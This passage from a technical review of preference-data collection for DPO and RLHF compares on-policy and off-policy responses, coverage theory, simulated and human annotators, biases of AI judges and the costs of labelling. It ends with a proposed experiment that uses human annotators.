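A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, because each one eliminates a single response. Pukdee and colleagues argue that the extra effort can be modest because a tournament finds the best of N with at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds, which is four for N = 16. The 2,048 pairs would then need 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs need. Their advice could still hold for images, where people may spot the best of 16 at a glance, but it is unlikely to hold for long answers.

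*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also favours more prompts over more responses per prompt, provided that both take the same amount of compute. That result is about allocating compute for reinforcement learning, in which no annotator reads the responses.

Annotators can also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models learned more from these comparisons than from comparisons within a single prompt, with another reward model as the annotator. The benefit was greatest when the responses to each prompt were very similar. However, a person might find it hard to judge whether an answer about wine stains is better than a wedding toast. DPO also can't use these labels without modification, because the term Z(x) cancels only when both responses answer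 the same prompt.

None of these experiments had people label deep and shallow datasets of equal cost. It also remains to be tested whether DPO does better on all the pairs in a ranking than on more prompts with one pair each. Jinnai and Honda always labelled two responses per prompt in their AEPO experiments, so their results don't answer either question. Labelling four of the 128 candidates on half as many prompts would widen the quality gap further, but AEPO may already have widened it enough that losing half the prompts would outweigh the benefit.

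## Whether responses must come from the model being trained

AEPO selects responses that are typical of a pool of candidates, but these are typical of the model being trained only if that model wrote the candidates. Researchers call the model's own responses on-policy and responses from other models off-policy, because "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for how a system behaves. The difference is partly one of degree, since the SFT model's own responses are on-policy before the first DPO update and become slightly less so with every update.

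### What an off-policy label leaves open

Suppose an SFT model, asked about the wine stain, recommends bleach 80% of the time, salt and cold water 15% of the time, and throwing the shirt away 5% of the time. The developer has an annotator label one pair of responses that another model wrote. The annotator prefers salt and cold water to throwing the shirt away, and nobody labels the bleach answer.

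The DPO loss for this pair depends only on how the ratio between the two labelled answers changes. If training raises the ratio from 3 to 30, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.58. Very different models have exactly that loss:

| Model | Bleach | Salt and cold water | Throw the shirt away |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Trained model 1 | 98% | 1.94% | 0.06% |
| Trained model 2 | 80% | 19.4% | 0.6% |
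| Trained model 3 | 7% | 90% | 3% |

How the model stores its probabilities determines which of these outcomes is closest to what training produces. In the simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable score. The updates then raise the score for salt, lower the score for throwing the shirt away by the same amount, and leave the score for bleach alone. Bleach ends up at 62%, salt at 37% and throwing the shirt away at 1%. Bleach is still the usual answer, and has become less common only because probabilities must sum to 1. If salt had started at 5% and throwing the shirt away at 15%, the same updates would at first have made bleach more common, up to 82%. A real model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so the probability of bleach could change much more in either direction.

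No DPO label acts directly on a response that is absent from the data, so the surest way to stop a model from recommending bleach is to label a pair in which a response recommends it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) goes further, stating a theorem that a DPO update leaves the probability of an absent response unchanged. This can't be exactly right, because probabilities sum to one, so the others have to change whenever the total for the labelled pair does.

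### Full and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make this precise with the idea of coverage. They assume that the SFT model wrote the labelled responses. Its data cover another model π if π never makes any response more than C times as likely as the SFT model does:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

In the example, a model that always recommends throwing the shirt away needs C = 20, because the SFT model gives that answer 5% of the time. If the SFT model gave it one time in a million, C would have to be a million.

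Full coverage, which Song, Swamy and colleagues call global, requires the bound to hold for every model that training could produce. Local coverage requires it only for models within a certain distance of the SFT model. They measure this distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses.

DPO has a performance guarantee only under full coverage. With full coverage, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error, on the data, of the rewards that DPO implicitly learns. The proof that a weaker condition is not enough uses three responses, of which the SFT model writes only the first two. Suppose DPO underestimates the reward of both by 0.01. At β = 0.1, this multiplies each of their probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, and the missing 9.5% goes to the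 third response. The margin between the first two is still correct, so the error does not change the DPO loss. But because the SFT model never writes the third response, the trained model's KL divergence from the SFT model is infinite, and so is the penalty in the objective.

The infinite penalty arises only in the idealised example, because a real language model gives every text a nonzero probability. If the SFT model generated the third response one time in a billion, the penalty would be only about 0.17. The harm from the error would then depend mainly on how bad the third response is, and the labels contain no direct evidence about that.

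Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage because it generates new responses throughout training and uses them to measure and penalise the KL divergence directly. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. This is loose, and Song, Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that a model within the limit can still make some responses vastly more likely.

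The reward model scores these new responses, so no person labels them. The theory therefore supports generating on-policy responses during training, which costs little, but it much less clearly supports paying people to judge them. Song, Swamy and colleagues used this idea in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed from fresh, unlabelled responses.

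When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, a model with 2.8 billion parameters had a win rate of 50.5% after HyPO and 44.4% after DPO. Its KL divergence was 49 after HyPO and 69 after DPO. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7% after HyPO and 28.4% after DPO. HyPO needed no more labels than DPO in either case. It still did worse on summaries than full reinforcement learning, so keeping the model close to its starting point is probably not the only benefit of fresh responses.

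### When training generalises to unseen responses

Coverage of individual responses is a very strict standard, since no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of possible texts. DPO works in practice because models generalise from responses they have seen. Suppose three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reward is the first feature plus ten times the second. The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10. If annotators compare only the first two answers, a model that scores answers by these features can still learn that the second feature is the valuable one. Starting from equal probabilities and with β = 1, the ideal trained model gives the unseen third answer 99% of the time. Both labelled answers become less likely, including the one that annotators preferred. (The example comes from Song, Swamy and colleagues, but their printed reward has the two weights the other way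 round, which would make the first answer the best.)

In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, training with DPO on comparisons among 50 of them also made the best response more likely, even though it was among the other 50. In a second simulation, the 500 responses shared no features, so a label on one gave no information about any other. The average probability of the unlabelled responses still rose, whatever their quality. Off-policy labels are therefore safest when the differences between the labelled responses also matter for the answers the model normally gives.

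### The experiments of 2024

Most of the experimental evidence for using on-policy data dates from 2024. Online DPO, which *Random Is Hard to Beat* credits to Guo and colleagues, keeps the data close to what the current model writes, but it needs new labels for every batch. Two other groups kept a fixed set of human or simulated human labels, trained a model on them, and used that model to judge the new responses.

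In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when it matters that responses come from the current version of the model. They based rewards on response length, which they could measure exactly. In one task, the shortest responses earned the highest reward, but the SFT model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best length was the average length in the dataset, so the model already wrote good responses. They varied how many responses the model generated at a time, from 64 to 256, while each update used 64. With batches of 256, the last update on each batch therefore used responses generated three updates earlier.

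Fresher responses led to faster learning and better results when the best responses were rare, but made almost no difference when they were common. The advantage was largest when the preference data also differed from the SFT model's output because 95% of the responses had been cut short. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model also earned higher rewards with fresher responses on AlpacaFarm prompts. However, eight passes over the same batch of responses worked about as well as one with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that limits the influence of outdated responses.

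*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and a set of chatbot comparisons. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled existing pairs of responses in place of human annotators. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on those pairs. The online method first used the same pairs to train a second, smaller preference model, which then judged new responses at each step. Both methods used IPO, a close relative of DPO.

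The online method reached a higher peak win rate than the offline method on all four tasks, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence. The difference was clearest for summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so careless tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether the online method did better simply because it saw better data. The online run produced 128,000 pairs, 32 at each of 4,000 steps. Training offline on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on every task except the chatbot comparisons. Both runs used the same responses and labels, so the advantage came from receiving each pair when it matched the model's current behaviour. A little shuffling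 did no harm, so the match evidently need not be exact.

Offline training improved the SFT model only slightly when the fully trained online model wrote both responses in every pair, even though these responses were better. Tang and colleagues report that data close to the SFT model's own output was more effective. Geng and colleagues later got a similar result with pairs written by two of the largest Qwen models.

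### Training on other models' responses

However, there is a good deal of evidence that off-policy pairs work. Geng and colleagues matched the results of the original Tülu 3 preference data using pairs that two small Qwen models wrote. Melikidze and colleagues note that developers have since used this method for the published model families Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Melikidze and colleagues' own results, and the slight improvement in Dolly, also came from pairs that other models wrote.

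Pan and colleagues tested which properties of such data matter. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model and collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. The responses almost certainly all came from other models. A reward model ranked the five responses to each prompt. The table shows the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The SFT model scored 12.7%.

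| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5% |
| Best | Third | 34.2% |
| Best | Second | 33.6% |
| Second | Worst | 30.9% |
| Third | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8% |

Every combination at least doubled the SFT model's win rate, so responses from other models can be useful. Replacing the chosen response changed the win rate by up to 11 points, compared with only three for the rejected response. Scores on other benchmarks changed less and did not always improve with a better chosen response.

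Because a better chosen response also widens the quality gap, Pan and colleagues varied the two separately. With the same chosen responses, a gap more than three times as wide added only 0.8 points in one comparison, and a gap nearly twice as wide added 1.4 in another. With gaps of about the same size, better chosen and rejected responses added seven to nine points. These results may still be consistent with the case for wide gaps, because all these datasets had some gap, and Geng and colleagues had found that the benefit levels off as the gap widens. The two groups disagree more about whether the chosen response has to be good.

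Pan and colleagues support their view with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. If $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, drawn independently, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When β = 1 and the SFT model writes the rejected responses, this reduces to $\pi_c$, so training can at best copy the chosen responses. They take this as a sign that the quality of the chosen responses limits the result. But at the usual β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. If a response is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, the formula multiplies its original probability by 1,024 before rescaling, so the trained model can go well beyond its examples. For instance, when Geng and colleagues taught a model to prefer three headings to two, it wrote 81.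 The coverage problem also applies here, because the ratio is 0/0 for a response that appears in neither distribution, which leaves the formula undefined.

Pan and colleagues tested on-policy data directly by including rejected responses from the model being trained. In a dataset with good chosen responses, doing this for 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, while 20% gave 39.2%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by about two points. With poor chosen responses, the same change raised the win rate by only about two points. They stopped at 20% because other researchers had reported unstable training with more. A small amount of on-policy data may therefore provide most of the benefit, at least when the chosen responses are good.

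On-policy responses add more when an annotator compares them with each other than when they serve only as rejected responses. The comparisons help when the labels separate the model's better tendencies from its worse ones. Pan and colleagues kept a fixed set of good responses as the chosen ones and rejected whatever the current model wrote. This did barely better than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, at 37.6% compared with 35.8%. When training lowers the probability of responses sampled at random from the model, the updates cancel out on average because the probabilities must still sum to 1. For small β, DPO in this set-up is approximately fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a KL penalty.

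The results of 2024 and 2025 conflict less than they first appear to. Tang and colleagues used small models and measured the best performance each method could reach, while the later experiments mostly tested whether off-policy pairs could improve an SFT model at all. Off-policy responses may also be closer than they used to be to what the trained model would write, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that 15 recent models kept comparing time to a river. Such similarity is less likely in an unusual language or a specialised field, where a model may make mistakes that others don't.

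### Sampling pairs to match the objective

Even pairs drawn from the current model are not quite ideal for DPO. Write Δ* for the true reward difference between two responses, Δ for the implicit margin, and g for the direction that makes the first response more likely relative to the second. For pairs drawn from the current model, the update that improves the true objective fastest and the average DPO update are proportional to

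$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta^* - \Delta)\, g\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta))\, g\big]$$

The sigmoid in the second expression makes DPO respond less to pairs that the model already separates widely. Suppose the margin is 0.1 too small on two pairs. On the first, it is 0 and should be 0.1, so the DPO factor is 0.025. On the second, it is 2 and should be 2.1, so the factor is only 0.010, although both errors count equally in the true objective. To correct for this, a sampler would have to draw pairs like the second about two and a half times as often as pairs like the first.

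*PILAF* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model generates pairs to remove this mismatch. Han and colleagues describe the method as aligning the gradient of the preference loss with that of the true objective. Feng and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and collected new labels either after every pass over the data or after every update. In both settings, PILAF produced models with higher rewards and lower KL divergence than the alternatives they tried. When they collected labels after each pass, it cut the cost of annotation and computing by more than 40%.

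That saving is relative to other ways of sampling fresh pairs, so it doesn't show that fresh labels are cheaper than a fixed dataset. The method also needs an annotator available throughout training. Han and colleagues instead select all their pairs from the SFT model's responses before labelling begins, because coordinating human annotators is expensive and developers often send them comparisons in large batches.

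### When labels go out of date

On-policy labels lose some of their value as the model changes. For example, a comparison between two answers that recommend bleach becomes nearly useless once the model stops recommending it. A reward model also becomes outdated. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model became less accurate as the trained model moved away from the responses in the original dataset.

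At $1.30 per label, a fixed dataset of 10,000 pairs costs $13,000, but several models can share it. Suppose fresh pairs, sampled from the model being trained, are more useful, so each model needs only 6,000 of them, which cost $7,800. Fresh labels are cheaper for one model, but for two models they cost $15,600. The fixed dataset is therefore cheaper for two or more models if it works about as well for the later ones as for the first. Fresh labels also cause delays, since annotators have to wait for each new version of the model.

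Reusing old labels saves little money when a language model supplies them. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues paid, one vote on each of 10,000 pairs would cost about three dollars. Labelling throughout training then makes sense if the simulated annotator is good enough.

For a developer who pays people and trains one model, labelling the SFT model's own responses in a single batch is a reasonable compromise. These responses are on-policy at the start of training, when Tang and colleagues' results suggest that on-policy data helps, and the developer can still inspect the whole dataset. If the model then has to change a great deal, the developer can generate fresh responses and either score them with a reward model trained on the same labels or use them unlabelled, as in HyPO. New human labels are most likely to be worth buying when the SFT model almost never gives the good answers, or when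 the trained model has started making mistakes that were not in the first batch. Under the contract that Lambert describes, labels arrive in weekly batches, so a developer could retrain between deliveries and use the newer model to generate the next batch of responses.

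## Whether results from simulated annotators hold for people

Most of the experiments on selecting responses used simulated annotators, although selection is meant to save human effort. Jinnai and Honda acknowledge this mismatch and would like to see AEPO tested with human annotators.

### What a simulated annotator leaves out

Unlike a person, a reward model gives a response the same score every time and takes no longer on a hard comparison than an easy one. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts disagreements between annotators by cause. The causes include different tastes in length and format, and different views on when a model should refuse a request. One person may want a one-line answer, while another wants an explanation. A reward model applies the same preferences to all such pairs.

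People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The standard error is over five percentage points, but even at 78%, about two standard errors higher, more than a fifth of the choices would have changed.

Human annotators' attention also varies. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) describes a Korean dataset whose hired annotators took 150 seconds per evaluation on average. In about 8% of cases, two annotators' scores differed by more than two points. Often one of them had rushed through several responses and given them all the same score, or had spent over 1,000 seconds on an evaluation, perhaps after losing concentration.

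### How AlpacaFarm simulated people

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tried to build some of this variation into a simulation. They created 13 simulated annotators from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model by varying the prompts. One prompt asked the model to prefer long responses, and another asked it to prefer short ones. For training, they also flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model by several methods, once on simulated labels and once on crowdworkers' labels for 10,000 pairs.

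The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker. The simulated and human rankings of methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation is 0.94 without the models, such as GPT-4, that Dubois and colleagues evaluated but did not train.

This is good evidence that simulated annotators can be used to compare training methods, but much weaker evidence that they can be used to compare selection rules. The 0.94 figure comes from six models whose human win rates range from 38% to 55%, while the selection rules in AEPO's main test were mostly two or three points apart. All the training methods also learned from randomly sampled pairs. The only result for DPO, which most of the selection experiments use, is with simulated labels.

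With human labels or noisy simulated ones, optimising harder against the reward model eventually lowered the win rate. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not decline, and picking the best of 1,024 responses appeared much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. Using a perfectly consistent annotator, as many selection experiments do with a reward model, can therefore rank methods in the wrong order.

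However, a realistic simulator doesn't necessarily produce good training labels. When people judged the outputs, models trained with PPO had win rates of 43% using the noisy labels, 50% using GPT-4's labels and 55% using human labels, compared with 44% for the SFT model.

For selection, the main weakness is that a random flip is equally likely for every pair, whether one answer is excellent and the other is nonsense or the two are nearly equal. The added noise therefore harms a rule that picks close pairs no more than it harms other rules. The 13 annotators probably disagree more about close pairs, which restores some realism.

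### What close pairs cost

Human annotators probably make most of their errors on close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested only on pairs in which one response was judged "much better", because judgements of "slightly better" were too inconsistent. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), people decided whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Two annotators agreed 56% to 69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% on clear ones. The task was classification rather than comparison, but it shows how far agreement can fall on contested topics.

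Suppose a label identifies the response that most people prefer with probability a, and the developer has no idea beforehand which one that is. The label then provides 1 − H(a) bits of information, where H is the binary entropy:

$$H(a) = -a \log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

| Probability that the label is right | Bits per label | Labels needed to match one that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
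| 85% | 0.39 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 13.4 |

If accuracy falls from 85% to 60%, a label loses more than nine tenths of its information. Taking the majority of three people's labels raises accuracy on the close pair only from 60% to 65%. If 85% and 60% are instead rates of agreement between two annotators who make independent errors, each annotator would be right about 92% or 72% of the time. The labels would then provide 0.59 and 0.15 bits, a loss of about three quarters.

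The earlier calculation, in which Fisher information was highest for evenly matched pairs, was about estimating the size of the reward difference. An even split between annotators is good evidence that this difference is close to zero. But DPO uses each label only to indicate which response is better, and a label on a close pair is weak evidence of that.

Rules that select pairs with wide quality gaps, such as DRTS and DeltaUCB, should therefore have an advantage with human labels. AEPO may also benefit when λ is high enough to avoid near-duplicates. InfoMax and other rules that choose pairs with small predicted margins should do worse with people than in simulation. The effect on Yang and colleagues' rule is harder to predict, because a pair with a small implicit margin can still have a wide quality gap.

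An easily predicted label adds less information, but it can still add more than a noisy one. If the developer is already 95% sure which response people prefer, a label with 85% accuracy adds 0.08 bits. That is nearly three times what a label with 60% accuracy adds when the developer has no idea which response they prefer.

Close pairs may also take longer to label. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) assumes, as part of its model of decisions in general, that people hesitate more when two options are close in value. For text responses, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports an average of 79 seconds per comparison, including ratings of both responses. If close pairs took twice as long as clear ones, an hour spent on clear pairs in the table's example would yield 27 times as much information as an hour spent on close pairs.

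### Ranking more than two responses

The assumption that annotation effort grows linearly with the number of responses is also doubtful for people. Jinnai and Honda cite evidence that ranking gets disproportionately harder as options are added, and point out that ignoring this favours West-of-N over AEPO. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) considered showing their experts responses from more than three models, but settled on three because longer displays were too demanding.

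Labelling four responses per prompt could stop being the best choice if people compare responses two at a time. An annotator then needs at least four comparisons to find the best and worst of four responses, and at least ten to find the best and worst of eight. If every comparison costs the same, 1,000 comparisons cover 1,000 prompts with two responses each, 250 with four or 100 with eight. Multiplying the expected gap between the best and worst responses by the square root of the number of prompts gives 35.7, 32.6 and 28.5 respectively, so two responses are best. Four were best in the earlier calculation because it assumed that cost grows in proportion to the number of responses.

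The actual effort probably lies between these two assumptions, because an annotator can remember a response after reading it once. It should be closer to linear for short answers than for long ones.

### Selection can expose a judge's biases

A simulated annotator's mistakes are often systematic, so collecting more of its labels doesn't average them out. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show why a judge that does well on random pairs may do badly on selected ones. Let δ(z) be the judge's probability of preferring the first response in pair z minus the human probability, and X(z) the difference between the two responses' features. The judge pushes the learned reward in the wrong direction when the average

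$$b = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(z)\,X(z)\big]$$

over the labelled pairs is not zero. Suppose the judge overrates longer answers by ten percentage points on factual questions and underrates them by ten on requests for advice. In an even mix, the errors cancel. If the selection rule picks factual questions 80% of the time, they leave a net bias of six points towards length.

Du and colleagues tested this with 49,635 archived human votes from Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between models' answers, and labels from 17 AI judges. They measured regret, which is how far a language model optimised for the learned reward would be from one optimised for a reward fitted to separate human votes. Lower is better:

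| How the pairs for the AI judge were selected | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Most uncertain pairs | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random pairs | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Design that allows for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than collecting no new labels. The last rule discounts comparisons where a judge's bias could be mistaken for a human preference. If there is one reward feature and one bias feature, and their correlation across the selected pairs is ρ, only 1 − ρ² of the apparent information is about human preferences, which is 36% when ρ = 0.8.

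The differences in accuracy are tiny, and Du and colleagues did not train a language model. Their method also relies on 8,575 earlier comparisons labeled by both humans and AI. At $1.30 each, the human labels alone would cost about $11,000, so the method is poorly suited to a developer without annotations.

### If AI labels cost almost nothing

AI labels cost much less than human ones, so one could object that choosing which responses to label doesn't matter if an AI judge can label everything. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid $300 per 1,000 human labels and $12 per 1,000 simulated ones. In 2026, Hakimi and colleagues paid 8.3 cents for a human label on a short comment and a tenth of a cent for one from GPT-5.2. Banerjee and colleagues' figures imply that one human label on a preference pair costs as much as about 4,000 AI votes. Human labels are not always that expensive. Annotators for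 *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, although three people judged each pair.

AI labels can also be good. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured agreement across 14 text-annotation projects, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models scored 0.329 with the original human coders, and crowdworkers scored 0.199. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a study with 288 participants in which an AI judge agreed with the human majority on 72% of comparisons between arguments.

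Hakimi and colleagues found that classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. Active selection gave no reliable improvement over random selection with either kind of label. Their result depended on splitting the task into two simple questions, and they still needed people to label the test data.

A developer may not need a judge. *Dr. SoW* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores a response by dividing its probability under a well-aligned model by its probability under a less aligned one and taking the logarithm. This is DPO's implicit reward, except that the two models can be chosen more freely. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct on the resulting labels raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 17.8 points, to 40.7%. But in tests with 221 pairs of models, accuracy was close to 50% when the two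 models were about equally aligned. The method needs a model that already reflects the desired preferences, and such a model may not exist for a small community.

So the objection is largely right for everyday requests that AI judges handle well. A developer can have a judge score all 128 candidates, then choose which responses to train on. Selecting what people should label still matters where AI judges are unreliable or untested. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) suggests choosing the annotator along with the example, so that a person labels some examples and a language model labels others.

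### Where people are still needed

AI judges are known to favour long responses and responses in particular positions in the prompt. Dubois and colleagues found that people also favour length, with crowdworkers preferring the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64% of the time. Swapping the order of the responses deals with position bias, but other biases are harder to notice without human labels. Human labels can also mislead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that agreement with people means little if they have no settled view on the question.

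Expert fields are one area where human labels are useful. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used AI judges to review suggestions for improving user interfaces. GPT-5.4 was too favourable, with a false positive rate of 43%. Its agreement with the human majority (Cohen's kappa) was 0.40, or 0.48 after a one-sentence instruction to judge more conservatively. GPT-5.5 reached 0.591, compared with 0.724 between human experts. The gap between AI judges and experts is closing, but a developer would need some expert labels to measure it.

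The case for human annotators is stronger when labels depend on local norms. Jinnai and Honda cite evidence that ChatGPT fits American culture better than others, and their Japanese morality test relied on human answers about right and wrong. For low-resource languages, Hakimi and colleagues suggest that AI labels could make up for a shortage of qualified annotators. That may be the only affordable option, but a model that writes a language badly will probably also be bad at judging responses in it, so native speakers should at least check a sample.

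Sometimes none of the candidate responses is good, so judging them isn't enough. Sencar and colleagues wanted a model to follow principles from Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven experts wrote prompts, read three models' responses to each, and kept the prompts with at least one unacceptable response. They then wrote a better answer, edited a model's answer or drew on outside sources. This produced 5,386 preference pairs. In 91% of them the accepted response is expert-written, though some of these may be lightly edited model responses. For about a third of the prompts, the experts rejected three responses, which were usually all they had been shown.

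The expert answers were most useful for supervised fine-tuning. In a blind comparison on 150 new prompts, senior experts preferred the model fine-tuned on these answers in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs to DPO training brought a smaller advantage, 28.0% to 20.9%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). The pairs made up less than 3% of the DPO data, and fine-tuning had already taught the model most of the accepted answers. Pan and colleagues' finding that DPO with fixed chosen responses does little more than fine-tuning may also help explain the smaller advantage.

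The three senior experts had helped define the principles, but they often disagreed about individual prompts. Their agreement on the comparison that tested the preference pairs was 0.036, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

### An experiment with people

An experiment could test whether the simulated results hold for people by having people and a simulated annotator label the same pairs. A single SFT model would generate all the candidate responses, and four rules would each select pairs from them: random selection, AEPO at λ = 1, DRTS and choosing pairs with small implicit margins. Each rule would get the same number of annotator hours rather than the same number of labels, so a rule that selected pairs that take longer to judge would get fewer labels. At 79 seconds per pair, 110 hours would yield about 5,000 labels. A second person would judge a tenth of the pairs to show how agreement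 changes with the quality gap between the responses.

The developer would then train DPO models separately on the human and simulated labels, with several runs for each rule. People would compare these models' responses with those of the corresponding random-pair models. Each comparison needs about 2,200 test prompts to detect a 53% win rate reliably. At $1.30 per judgement, the whole experiment would cost about $46,000, less than a tenth of the vendor contract that Lambert describes.

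If the selection rules ranked in the same order with human and simulated labels, the simulated comparisons would be much more credible for ordinary requests. If small-margin selection did well only with simulated labels, its apparent advantage probably came from using an annotator that has no difficulty choosing between close responses. A smaller version of the experiment, with four responses per prompt, could measure how long people take to rank them and show whether the linear cost assumption is close enough.
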